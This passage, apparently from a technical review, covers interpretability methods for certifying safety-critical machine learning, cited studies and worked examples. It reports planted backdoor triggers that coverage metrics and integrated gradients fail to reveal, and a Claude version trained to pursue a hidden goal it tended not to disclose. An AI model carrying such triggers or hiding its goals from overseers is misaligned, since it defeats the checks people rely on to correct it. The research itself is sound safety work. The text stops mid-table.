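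Their main experiment used 30,066 messages from Telegram channels about the war in Ukraine, with a simple model that predicted which messages users would forward most. As the news changed between January and May, coverage fell from 0.93 to 0.82, while S hardly moved. When they cut the training set from 4,000 messages to 300, S rose from 0.13 to 0.33, while coverage stayed at 0.91. Each measure revealed a problem that the other did not. Reddit posts about climate showed the same pattern. Pruning 70% of the model's weights raised S to 0.26 and left coverage at 0.88.

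They also planted a rare cue in the training messages, so that an attacker could later make the model rate any message as popular by adding the cue. The attack's success rate rose from 28% to 88%. Coverage stayed near 0.90, and accuracy on similar data improved from 73% to 89%. S rose with the attack's success rate, from 0.10 to 0.18, but stayed below the limit of 0.20, so the model would still have qualified for the proposed certificate.

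A test on a language model with 1.5 billion weights had worse results. A planted phrase gave the attacker almost complete control, and neither coverage nor integrated gradients revealed it. Integrated gradients always gives a score of zero to an input that equals its baseline, so attributions on ordinary text cannot expose a phrase that ordinary text never contains. In the theorem, an "explanation" is the network's sensitivity to each input, which directly reveals a dormant weight. Most popular methods do not report this sensitivity.

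Even without attributions, a tester who switched on the ice sensor would find the fault, and so would a verifier that allowed the input to vary from 0 to 1. A robustness proof covers inputs that no test has sampled, although Shakhovska and colleagues class certified robustness with the measures that cannot detect such faults.

The envelope also measures change rather than faithfulness. If a network for chest X-rays relied on hospital markers from the start, the reference φ₀ would already include them, and S would stay at zero as long as the network kept making the same mistake.

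## Models designed to be interpretable

A post-hoc explanation can differ from what the network computed. An interpretable model avoids this problem because a person can follow its calculation directly. Researchers disagree about how much accuracy a developer gives up by choosing such a model.

### Rudin's argument

Rudin (2018) argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of opaque models with separate explanations. Any such explanation must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the model on every input could replace the model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in one case out of ten, and the user cannot tell which cases those are.

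Rudin also called it a myth that interpretability necessarily costs accuracy. Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 pieces of information. On data from Broward County, Florida, its error rates were similar to those of three rules, which predict an arrest within two years if the person is:

- a man aged 18 to 20;
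- aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences;
- of any age with more than three earlier offences.

A program found these rules by minimising the error rate plus a penalty for each rule. With a penalty of 0.01, it adds a rule only if the rule cuts the error rate by at least one percentage point. The short list also gives clerks fewer chances to make typing errors. If they mistype 1% of entries, 73% of forms with 130 entries (1 − 0.99¹³⁰) contain at least one error.

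Rudin's theoretical argument is that many different models usually fit a limited dataset about equally well. A larger group of these good models is more likely to include a simple one. Finding a simple model can take a lot of computing time and expert effort, but she considers this worthwhile when a flawed model could do serious harm.

*No silver bullet* objects that "interpretable" has no rigorous definition and that models described this way still need explaining. Even a tiny decision tree can need explaining. Suppose the tree sounds an alarm if A is true or, failing that, if B is true. When A is false and B is true, the path through the tree includes both facts, although B alone is enough to trigger the alarm.

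### Additive models and the asthma rule

An additive model gives each feature its own curve and adds up the results. To predict a patient's risk of death, it works as follows:

1. It finds the patient's value on each curve, such as age 86, and reads off a score.
2. It adds all the scores to a baseline: s = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ).
3. It converts the total into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)).

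Some versions add terms for pairs of features, which a person can inspect as heatmaps.

In the mid-1990s, a US research project trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. Neural networks were the most accurate. But a less accurate system, which produced readable rules, had learned the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where they did better than average. A hospital that used the rule to send them home would have put them in danger.

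The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to remove it, but could not tell what else the networks had learned. For example, pregnant women might also have survived more often because they received extra care. They chose logistic regression for the project, an additive model whose curves are all straight lines.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reused one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 features. Its additive model had 56 terms, ten of them for pairs of features. The model also learned that asthma lowers risk, but this time a single graph showed the mistake. An expert can delete the asthma term or redraw its graph so that asthma raises the risk.

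Suppose a patient aged 86 has a fever above 41.5°C and asthma. The baseline is about −2.2, age adds 0.35 and the fever adds about 1. The table shows the effect of each correction, assuming that the asthma term is −0.3 (an invented value) and all other terms are zero.

| Asthma term | Total score | Predicted risk of death |
|---|---|---|
| −0.3 (as learned) | −1.15 | 24% |
| 0 (deleted) | −0.85 | 30% |
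| +0.3 (redrawn) | −0.55 | 37% |

The expert has to choose the new value from medical knowledge, since the data contain little information about asthmatic patients who did not receive intensive care. Deleting the term may also leave part of the pattern in place if another feature, such as wheezing, helps identify the same patients.

Caruana and colleagues found other suspicious curves. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, perhaps for the same reason as asthma. The curve for heart rate had a strange shape because the dataset recorded every normal rate as zero. Whether a curve needs correcting depends on how the model will be used. Caruana (2022) pointed out that the uncorrected model suits a health insurer, which wants to predict deaths under existing care, but not a doctor deciding on treatment.

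An additive model's curves can be readable but misleading. Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, found that different training methods can produce equally accurate additive models that contradict each other. Models that used only a few features could miss patterns in rare groups of patients. The curves can also be too irregular for an expert to check against medical knowledge, as Koike (2026) complains in *BAM*.

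### Accuracy on tables of data

Caruana and colleagues compared their models on the pneumonia data and on a second task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The table gives the AUC for each. Random forests and LogitBoost combine many decision trees and are hard to interpret.

| Model | Pneumonia deaths | Return to hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
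| Additive model | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| LogitBoost | 0.849 | 0.784 |

These results support Rudin, as the additive models matched or beat the opaque ones. The neural networks of the 1990s had an AUC about 0.02 higher than logistic regression on the same pneumonia data, so they roughly matched the additive model too. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, cite a later comparison of additive models as strong evidence against a trade-off. In their own tests of 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets, no method was consistently best for yes-or-no predictions, so a developer may have to try several.

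Other recent results are less favourable. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) compared additive models with XGBoost, a popular program that combines many decision trees, on 24 datasets. Its new method lets a feature's curve change with the values of other features. The method closed a median of 37% of the accuracy gap with XGBoost when predicting numbers and 31% when predicting categories, so most of the gap remained on a typical dataset.

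Additive models do worst when features act together. On a bicycle hire dataset, Koike measured a typical error of 100 for an additive model with one curve per feature and 49 for one that also used pairs of features. Koike's own model, which adds up 15 simple hill- or valley-shaped functions of two features each, had an error of 66. It is easier to read than the additive model with pairs, but less accurate.

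The best opaque models have also improved since Rudin wrote. TabArena, a benchmark of 51 datasets, ranks methods by Elo rating, in which a lead of 400 points means winning ten times out of eleven. In October 2026, according to *TabAbax* (2026), a neural network called TabFM had a rating of 1,781. LightGBM, one of the best programs that combine decision trees, had 1,410, so TabFM should beat it on about 89% of datasets. An interpretable model that matches such programs, as Caruana and colleagues' did, therefore no longer matches the best opaque model.

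An Elo rating measures how often a method wins, though, not whether the margin matters to a patient. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) also excluded data whose distribution shifts between training and testing, so its ranking would not reveal a fault like that of the pneumonia detector that recognised hospitals. Such faults are a main reason for wanting an interpretable model. Rudin proposes that anyone introducing an opaque model should have to report the accuracy of interpretable alternatives, which would at least show the difference in accuracy for that task.

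### Prototype networks for images

Additive models are of little use for images because a curve for one pixel means nothing. Rudin suggests copying the way experts explain pictures to each other, by pointing at parts and comparing them with known examples. A prototype network does this in three steps:

1. During training, it selects parts of training images as prototypes for each category, such as the head and the throat of a clay-coloured sparrow.
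2. For a new image, it calculates how closely any part of the image resembles each prototype.
3. It multiplies each similarity by a weight, adds up the results for each category and chooses the highest total.

Suppose a model compares a bird's head and throat with prototypes for each species. The similarities are 0.9 and 0.6 for the sparrow, and 0.4 and 0.7 for the finch. With equal weights, the sparrow scores 1.5 and the finch 1.1, so the model classifies the bird as a sparrow. An assessor can see which comparisons led to that result. The fault would be obvious if one of a model's prototypes for pneumonia were the metal token that identified a hospital.

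Steps 2 and 3 describe the network's actual computation, but a neural network also calculates the similarities, and why it rates two parts as alike remains opaque. Two patches might match because of their colour, their shape or the invisible compression traces that Stojnić and colleagues added to photographs.

Rudin reports that prototype networks are approximately as accurate as the ordinary networks they came from, though harder to train. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) extends the claim to the most challenging image benchmarks. For a hazardous use, "approximately" may not be good enough, since a one-point drop in percentage accuracy means one more error per hundred images.

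### Concept bottleneck models and leakage

A concept bottleneck model first scores a list of concepts that people have named, then makes its decision from those scores alone. For a chest X-ray, it might work like this:

1. A neural network scores "cloudy patch" at 0.9 and "fluid around the lung" at 0.7.
2. A simple formula, such as 3 × patch + fluid − 3, gives 0.4. A positive result means pneumonia.
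3. A radiologist checks the concepts. If the patch is only the shadow of a rib, the radiologist changes its score to 0, the result falls to −2.3 and the diagnosis changes.

This requires each score to carry information only about its concept. Leakage occurs when a score also carries other information that helps to predict the answer. Suppose the network scores every real patch 0.91 at a hospital where pneumonia is common and 0.81 at one where it is rare. Both scores correctly mean "patch present". If training produces the formula 20 × patch − 17, the results are 1.2 (pneumonia) and −0.8 (no pneumonia), so the diagnosis depends on the hospital. Leakage also undermines the radiologist's corrections. If the radiologist confirms the patch at the second hospital by changing 0.81 to 1, the result rises to 3 and the diagnosis reverses, although the radiologist agreed with the network that the patch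 was there.

Researchers measure leakage with mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reveals about another. Task leakage occurs when a predicted concept reveals more about the answer than the true concept does. Leakage between concepts occurs when two predicted concepts reveal more about each other than the true ones do. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports both for four designs, each trained once.

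| Design | Task leakage | Leakage between concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard concept bottleneck | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| Concept embedding (several numbers per concept) | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| Probabilistic | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| Energy-based | 0.002 | 0.000 |

The energy-based design has almost no leakage because it predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts. A low leakage score therefore does not prove that the concepts explain the decision. Other designs keep the concepts but add a side channel, which *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) treats as another route for leakage.

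Ordinary accuracy tests do not reveal leakage, because leakage does not directly reduce accuracy. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes a better test that tries to predict the answer from the concepts least related to it. If the predicted scores for those concepts work better than the concepts' true values, the scores are leaking.

One remedy is to round every concept score to 0 or 1. In the X-ray example, 0.91 and 0.81 both become 1, which removes the information about the hospital. But rounding also discards real uncertainty, because a score of 0.51 then counts as much as 0.99. If the listed concepts do not fully determine the diagnosis, a model without leakage has to be less accurate than one that uses the whole image. Researchers introduced concept embeddings to reduce this loss of accuracy, but *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept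 Bottleneck Models* (2025) warns that they tend to increase leakage. For this design, at least, there can be a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, which Rudin called a myth.

### Shields explained by decision trees

A developer can also leave the network opaque and make only the safety mechanism around it interpretable. Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, do this for reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. The safety mechanism is a shield, a run-time monitor that blocks risky actions before the network can take them.

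The shield needs a model of the environment that lists every possible state, the actions available in each, and the probability of every result. From this, a program calculates the risk of taking action a in state s:

risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × risk(s′),

where P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the action leads to state s′, and risk(s′) is the probability of a later accident if the system takes the safest actions from then on. Suppose an action leads to a state with a risk of 0.02 nine times out of ten, and otherwise to one with a risk of 0.6. Its risk is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.078, so a shield with a limit of 0.075 blocks it.

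The result is a huge table of permitted actions, which is as hard to read as a network. Rieder and colleagues therefore explain it with three small trees. In their example, a car is four metres from an obstacle and the shield does not let it keep its speed:

1. The first tree classifies the state as safe, critical, dangerous or already unsafe. This one is critical, meaning that some actions are too risky, because the distance is between 3 and 10 metres.
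2. The second tree shows which actions the shield allows. Below 5 metres, the car may only brake.
3. The third tree shows what would follow from the blocked action. If the car kept its speed, it would be two metres from the obstacle after one step, and even braking would then lead to a collision.

The first tree classifies every state in the model correctly, so unlike LIME or SHAP it does not approximate. Rieder and colleagues tested the method in three simulated settings: a grid of slippery ice with holes, a motorway, and a taxiway where an aircraft must stay within 0.8 metres of the centre line. The table gives the sizes for the last two.

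| Setting | Entries in the shield's table | Nodes in one full tree | Nodes in first tree | Average nodes in second tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes, fixed speed | 358 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Two lanes, variable speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 |
| Three lanes, fixed speed | 8,355 | 18 | 17 | 2.5 |
| Three lanes, variable speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45 |
| Taxiing | 1,105 | 39 | 21 | 6 |
| Taxiing on slippery ground | 1,107 | 37 | 33 | 5 |

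Splitting the explanation helps most in the complicated cases, although one of the second trees for two lanes and variable speed had 81 nodes. The trees stay small partly because engineers supplied useful quantities, such as the distance left before the car must act. On the ice, the trees grew when holes covered 20% of the grid. Rieder and colleagues measured clarity by the number of nodes and did not test whether people understood the trees.

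The shield also helped the network learn. On the ice, a network trained with a shield reached the goal, while one trained without it stayed near the start. But in the motorway setting with three lanes and variable speed, a few crashes occurred during training even though the shield allowed no risk. They happened because the shield's model did not exactly match the simulator, which is much easier to model than real traffic.

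The trees explain only why the shield blocks an action, not why the network selects a particular action from those that remain. The shield also needs the current state as input, which in a car may come from another neural network that estimates distances from camera images. If that network misses an obstacle, the shield will look up the wrong state and may allow the car to accelerate. The trees will explain that decision correctly without showing that the state was wrong.

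## Reading a network's internal representations

A decision tree can fully explain a shield while the network behind the shield remains opaque. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to recover the algorithm a network has learned, in terms a person can follow. It draws on the network's activations, the numbers its units output while it processes an input. Attribution scores the inputs, whereas mechanistic interpretability is used to find the steps between the inputs and the answer. If it fully succeeded, an assessor could review those steps much as they review source code. Most recent work concerns language models.

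### Features and superposition

A feature is a pattern of activations that corresponds to something recognisable, such as a mention of Texas or an unfamiliar name. Most units respond to several unrelated things rather than to a single feature. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has units by spreading each concept over many units.

Two activations, for example, can hold three features if each feature has its own direction: A is (1, 0), B is (−0.5, 0.87) and C is (−0.5, −0.87). A later layer reads a feature by multiplying each activation by the matching number in the feature's direction, adding the products and replacing a negative sum with zero. If only A is present, the activations are (1, 0) and the readings for A, B and C are 1, 0 and 0. If A and B are both present, the activations are (0.5, 0.87) and the readings for A and B are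 each 0.5, half their true strength. Superposition therefore works best when few features are present at once. It also makes single units hard to interpret, since all three features change the first activation.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to undo superposition. Its encoder turns the activations x into a much longer list of feature strengths a, setting every strength below a threshold to zero. Its decoder multiplies each strength by that feature's direction and adds up the results to give a reconstruction x̂. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, give the quantity that training minimises as

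‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖a‖₀.

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, the number of active features multiplied by a constant λ. Suppose the activations are (1, 0.2) and the autoencoder has learned the directions A, B and C.

| Features used | Strengths | Squared error | Total if λ = 0.1 | Total if λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 1.04 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
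| A | 1 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| A and B | 1.12 and 0.23 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.02 |

The best description is "A" with the larger penalty and "A and B" with the smaller one. The activations are the same in both cases, so the researcher's choice of λ partly determines which features appear.

The formula does not require the features to be the ones the network uses. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested whether four leading designs recover the true features of artificial activations, where those features were known. Three of the four designs recovered only 7% to 9% of them, although they accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations.

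Researchers label each feature by reading texts in which it is active, and these labels can be wrong. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) studied addition, where they could check a feature against every sum of two numbers below 100. They had labelled one feature as representing any answer ending in 5, but found that it represented adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. No such complete check exists for a concept like "harmful request".

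### Tracing circuits

A circuit is a set of features and the connections through which they produce a behaviour. Ameisen and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, trace circuits one prompt at a time:

1. They train a relative of the sparse autoencoder to imitate the model's layers of units using sparse features. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, it had 30 million features.
2. They run the prompt and record the difference between the imitation and the real model as "error nodes", which nobody can interpret.
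3. They calculate how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the output, and discard the weakest contributions. The result is a graph.
4. They suppress or strengthen features in the real model and check whether its output changes as the graph predicts.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes how Haiku completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The attribution graph ran from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and replacing the Texas features with California features changed the answer to Sacramento.

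Researchers also gave Haiku a medical case, a woman 30 weeks pregnant with abdominal pain, a headache and high blood pressure, and asked which other symptom to check. Its answer was visual disturbances. Features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active although the word was not in the prompt. When the researchers suppressed those features, the answer changed to reduced appetite, which fits a disorder of the bile ducts. This shows that the pre-eclampsia features influenced the original answer. A model's written reasoning cannot establish this, because it may not match the computation. When Haiku added 36 and 59, for example, its written explanation described carrying the 1, but its circuits had estimated the rough size of the sum and worked out the last digit separately.

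### Why familiar names can lead to invented answers

Pretraining encourages a language model to guess, and later training teaches it to decline some questions. Lindsey and colleagues looked for the mechanism behind declining by asking Haiku which sport Michael Jordan plays and which sport Michael Batkin plays. The model answered "Basketball" to the first question and apologised that it had no record of Batkin. The graphs suggested this mechanism:

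1. A group of "can't answer" features is active by default whenever a user addresses the assistant, and it promotes an apology.
2. Unfamiliar names activate "unknown name" features, which strengthen the "can't answer" features.
3. Familiar names activate "known answer" features, which suppress both of the other groups and let the model answer.

Interventions in the real model mostly supported this account.

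| Question | Intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Batkin's sport | Strengthen "known answer" | The model names a sport, such as chess |
| Jordan's sport | Suppress "known answer" | The model sometimes replies with words such as "Hypothetical" |
| Jordan's sport | Strengthen "unknown name" | The model still does not decline |

Lindsey and colleagues concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism, because the third result was unexpected and the interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity to have interesting effects.

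They then examined an error Haiku made without intervention. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named a famous paper that he did not write. Several "known answer" features were weakly active, and strongly suppressing them made the model decline to answer. For a less famous researcher, these features were inactive and the model declined without intervention. The mechanism seems to respond to whether a name is familiar, which is a poor guide to whether the model knows the fact in question.

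Ferrando and colleagues had found related features in Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and called an entity "known" if the model got at least two facts about it right and "unknown" if it got them all wrong. Some features were active almost only for one group or the other, across all four subjects. Strengthening an "unknown" feature made the two-billion-weight model decline nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities. Removing that feature's direction from the weights greatly reduced refusals, while strengthening the "known" feature reduced them only slightly. The effects were weaker in two larger models.

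Part of the reason is that later layers normally retrieve facts by attending to the entity's name, and the "unknown" feature reduces that attention.

If an assistant for aircraft mechanics works similarly, questions about obscure details of a famous aircraft may be more dangerous than questions about an aircraft absent from its training data. A tester can write such questions and count the invented answers without access to the model's weights.

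### Probes for false answers

A probe tests whether a network's activations predict an error, without tracing the circuit involved. The simplest kind, a linear probe, is a logistic regression that multiplies each activation by a weight and converts the sum into a probability. Researchers fit the weights using answers they have labelled true or false. The model already computes the activations when it answers, so running the probe adds almost no computation, whereas semantic entropy requires the model to generate several answers.

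In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025), Obeso, Arditi and colleagues trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations while a model was still writing. A language model with web search supplied the labels. The table gives results for Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion weights. One of the probes, the adapted probe, also makes small changes to the model itself. The last column shows the share of errors it caught when it wrongly flagged 10% of correct items.

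| Questions | Semantic entropy (AUC) | Linear probe (AUC) | Adapted probe (AUC) | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers (familiar) | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 72% |
| Short trivia (familiar) | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 95% |
| Long medical answers (new) | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 71% |
| Mathematics (new) | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 65% |

Suppose that long answers contain 1,000 names and dates, of which 50 are invented. The adapted probe, which catches 72% of invented items, would flag 36 of them along with 95 correct items. A person who checked all 131 flags would still miss the other 14 errors. Obeso and colleagues also used the probe to stop the model from answering, but meaningfully reducing false answers also removed about half of the correct ones. They consider the method insufficient for high-stakes use. Errors in their labels also limit it. In a test with planted errors, the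 labelling process found 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged items.

The good results on new subjects are not typical. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) examined a popular test set that mixes three tasks. A leading detector had an AUC of 0.73. A rule that ignored the answer and flagged every response to the task of turning structured data into text scored 0.71. It scored this well because a seven-billion-weight Llama 2 model hallucinated in 86% of those responses and about half of the others. Recognising the task is the same kind of shortcut as recognising the hospital in a chest X-ray.

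Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, tried to remove such shortcuts by adding the word "True" or "False" to each answer and training the probe to report whether that word was right. Each answer appeared equally often with a right and a wrong word, so the answer's length or style could not help the probe. The table compares AUCs on the question set used for training with AUCs on other sets.

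| Probe | Model | Familiar questions | New questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dubanowska and colleagues, linear | Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| Bhandari and colleagues, ordinary labels | Gemma 2, 2 billion weights | 0.77 | 0.65 and 0.54 |
| Bhandari and colleagues, new labels | Gemma 2, 2 billion weights | 0.76 | 0.74 and 0.65 |

Across three models and two new question sets, probes trained on the new labels did better in five of six comparisons. The labels may explain only part of this improvement, because the two kinds of probe also read the activations at different words. Obeso and colleagues' probes may transfer better because they were trained on long answers on many subjects. Training them only on short trivia lowered the AUC on long answers by about 0.10.

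The highest detection scores of 2026 come from easier conditions. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports AUCs of at least 0.997 on one set of questions and 0.904 to 0.925 on its hardest. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, reached an average of 0.952 with a linear probe on matched pairs of true and false texts. Most of the signal lay along a single direction in the activations, and removing that direction reduced detection to chance. But the direction differed between datasets, which would explain why a probe that works very well on familiar questions can fail on new ones.

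An operator often has no access to a commercial model's activations. *Grounding Probes* (2026) avoids this problem by passing the finished text through a second, open model, called the observer, and probing the observer's activations instead. The probes' AUC was lowest on summaries, at 0.770 to 0.838. Each probe works with only one observer model at one numeric precision, so a developer who changes either must refit the probe.

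### Autoencoders against simple probes

If sparse autoencoders find the concepts a model uses, a probe trained on their features should beat one trained on raw activations. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as telling whether a headline had appeared on a front page. For each task they chose the method that did best on validation data, first from five ordinary methods and then from those five plus autoencoder probes. They chose autoencoder probes for 14 tasks, but the average result on test data was slightly worse than with the ordinary methods alone.

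They hoped that autoencoders would help more with scarce or mislabelled data, but found no meaningful improvement there either. On eight tasks where the test data differed from the training data, the autoencoder probes often did worse than ordinary probes. One probe for the phrase "living room" relied partly on a feature for materials used in scientific experiments.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team got a similar result when they tried to detect harmful intent in unfamiliar requests. Linear probes did better than autoencoders, and the team made basic autoencoder research a lower priority. An autoencoder can still suggest a hypothesis that nobody thought to test, as the "unknown name" features did. To detect a known kind of error, a developer should start with a linear probe.

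### How much the circuits leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are successes. Several measurements from Ameisen and colleagues indicate what is missing:

- The imitation of Haiku's layers had a reconstruction error of 21.7%. For a smaller model with 18 layers it was 11.5%.
- When the imitation ran on its own in place of the smaller model's layers, it chose the same next word fragment in only 50% of cases. The test left out easy cases, in which the original was more than 80% confident.
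- In one representative graph, 61% of the influence on the output could be followed back to the words of the prompt. The remaining 39% began in error nodes.

The graphs also take the model's attention as given, so they do not explain why it attended to one word rather than another. Haiku correctly chose option B in a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph attributed this choice to a feature that is active after the letter B, but did not show how the model arrived at the correct year.

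The method works less well on unusual inputs. When a user disguised a request for malicious software with scrambled capitals and spelling, Haiku refused, but almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node. The method therefore explained little about how Haiku processed the kind of input that most concerns an assessor.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that tracing how a model processes a prompt of only tens of words takes a person a few hours. At three hours each, tracing 3,000 prompts would take one person about five years. If every trace succeeded and none found a faulty mechanism, the 3/n rule would show only that fewer than one similar prompt in 1,000 triggers one.

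A language model may use different circuits even for one simple task. *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) examined how three models complete sentences such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". The circuit changed systematically with the structure of the sentence. These circuits fell into groups, so an assessor might need to study only one example from each, but would first have to show that no group was missing.

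### What an assessor could use today

The probe, used as a run-time monitor, is the most usable product of this research. As with any other monitor, an assessor can ask for its miss rate and false alarm rate under the conditions of use. On present results it would be a weak monitor, because catching 72% of errors reduces the rate of undetected errors by a factor of less than four, and the 72% figure holds only for questions like those in the test. The adapted version of the probe also changes the model's weights, so earlier test results may no longer apply.

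Circuits can help with hazard analysis. The familiar-name mechanism points to a specific way an assistant could fail, and ordinary tests can then measure how often it fails that way. An intervention can support a narrow claim in a safety case, for instance that a diagnosis on certain prompts depended on features for the right disease.

These methods can also reveal unwanted functions. In a separate experiment described by Anthropic, researchers trained a version of Claude to pursue a hidden goal, which it tended not to disclose when asked. Examining the model's features revealed the goal. But finding one planted function does not show how many others a search would miss.

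Certification would require a claim that the identified mechanisms alone determine the network's safety-relevant outputs for every input in its operational design domain. Traceability supports this kind of claim for conventional software, but no published circuit analysis of a large language model comes close to supporting one. By default, the graphs include only features active on the chosen prompt, so a dangerous function that is inactive on every traced prompt would not appear in any of them.

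## Whether explanations help people catch errors

Attributions can be unfaithful and circuits leave most of a language model unexplained, but they would still be useful if they helped people notice mistakes. An operator, such as a pilot or a doctor, must accept or reject one output in seconds or minutes, while an engineer or assessor has weeks to compare thousands of outputs and run new tests. The evidence on whether explanations help is mostly discouraging for operators. It is more encouraging for engineers, but there is less of it.

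### Overreliance

*Show me the evidence* (2026) defines overreliance as accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong, or leaving a decision to the system when that is inappropriate. An explanation reduces overreliance only if it leads people to reject more wrong outputs. If it leads them to accept more outputs of every kind, their average accuracy still rises as long as the system is usually right, so the explanation will look successful in a study that reports only average accuracy.

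Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noted that in eight earlier studies, people helped by a system that explained its answers were less accurate than the system alone. In one study, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time on their own and 75% with the system's help. The system alone was right 87% of the time, so participants would have done better on average by always accepting its answer.

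For their own experiment, the researchers chose examples on which the system was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. Every assisted participant saw the system's answer and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. The explanations for reviews were highlighted words chosen by LIME or by a person, and those for logic questions were short written arguments.

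On beer reviews, people scored 82% alone, 89% when they saw the system's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw LIME's highlights. Adding an explanation did not significantly improve accuracy over showing the answer and confidence in any of the three tasks. For beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the system's answer raised people's accuracy when the answer was right and lowered it when the answer was wrong. Book reviews were an exception, perhaps because most people could see the system's mistakes themselves.

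One version also gave reasons for the second-best answer whenever the system's confidence was low. People then agreed with low-confidence answers less often, but their accuracy did not improve significantly, since doubting an answer did not tell them which one was right. They still liked the help more. On beer reviews, 70% rated the assistance useful when it included human-written explanations of this kind, compared with 57% when it showed only the system's confidence. User satisfaction is therefore poor evidence that an explanation improves accuracy.

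### Clinicians with a biased model

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether heatmaps protect clinicians from being misled by a deliberately biased model. The 457 participants, from 13 US states, read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. The study assigned each clinician two cases without AI, three with a standard model and three with a biased one. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the biased models' heatmaps highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

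The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from 73.0% without AI.

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heatmaps recovered about two points of the loss, which could be chance (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2 points). Even at the upper end of that interval, the clinicians would have done better with no model.

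Heatmaps add little to a sound model either. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with the model's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heatmap. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant.

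### Written explanations for patients and doctors

A language model can explain its answers in ordinary sentences, which are easier to follow than a heatmap. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, showed 623 people without medical training 12 photographs each and asked whether each picture showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI system advising them was right on ten of the photographs and wrong on two. The table shows the change in participants' accuracy, in percentage points, after they saw the system's advice.

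| Advice | System right | System wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Grad-CAM heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar pictures with the same label | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

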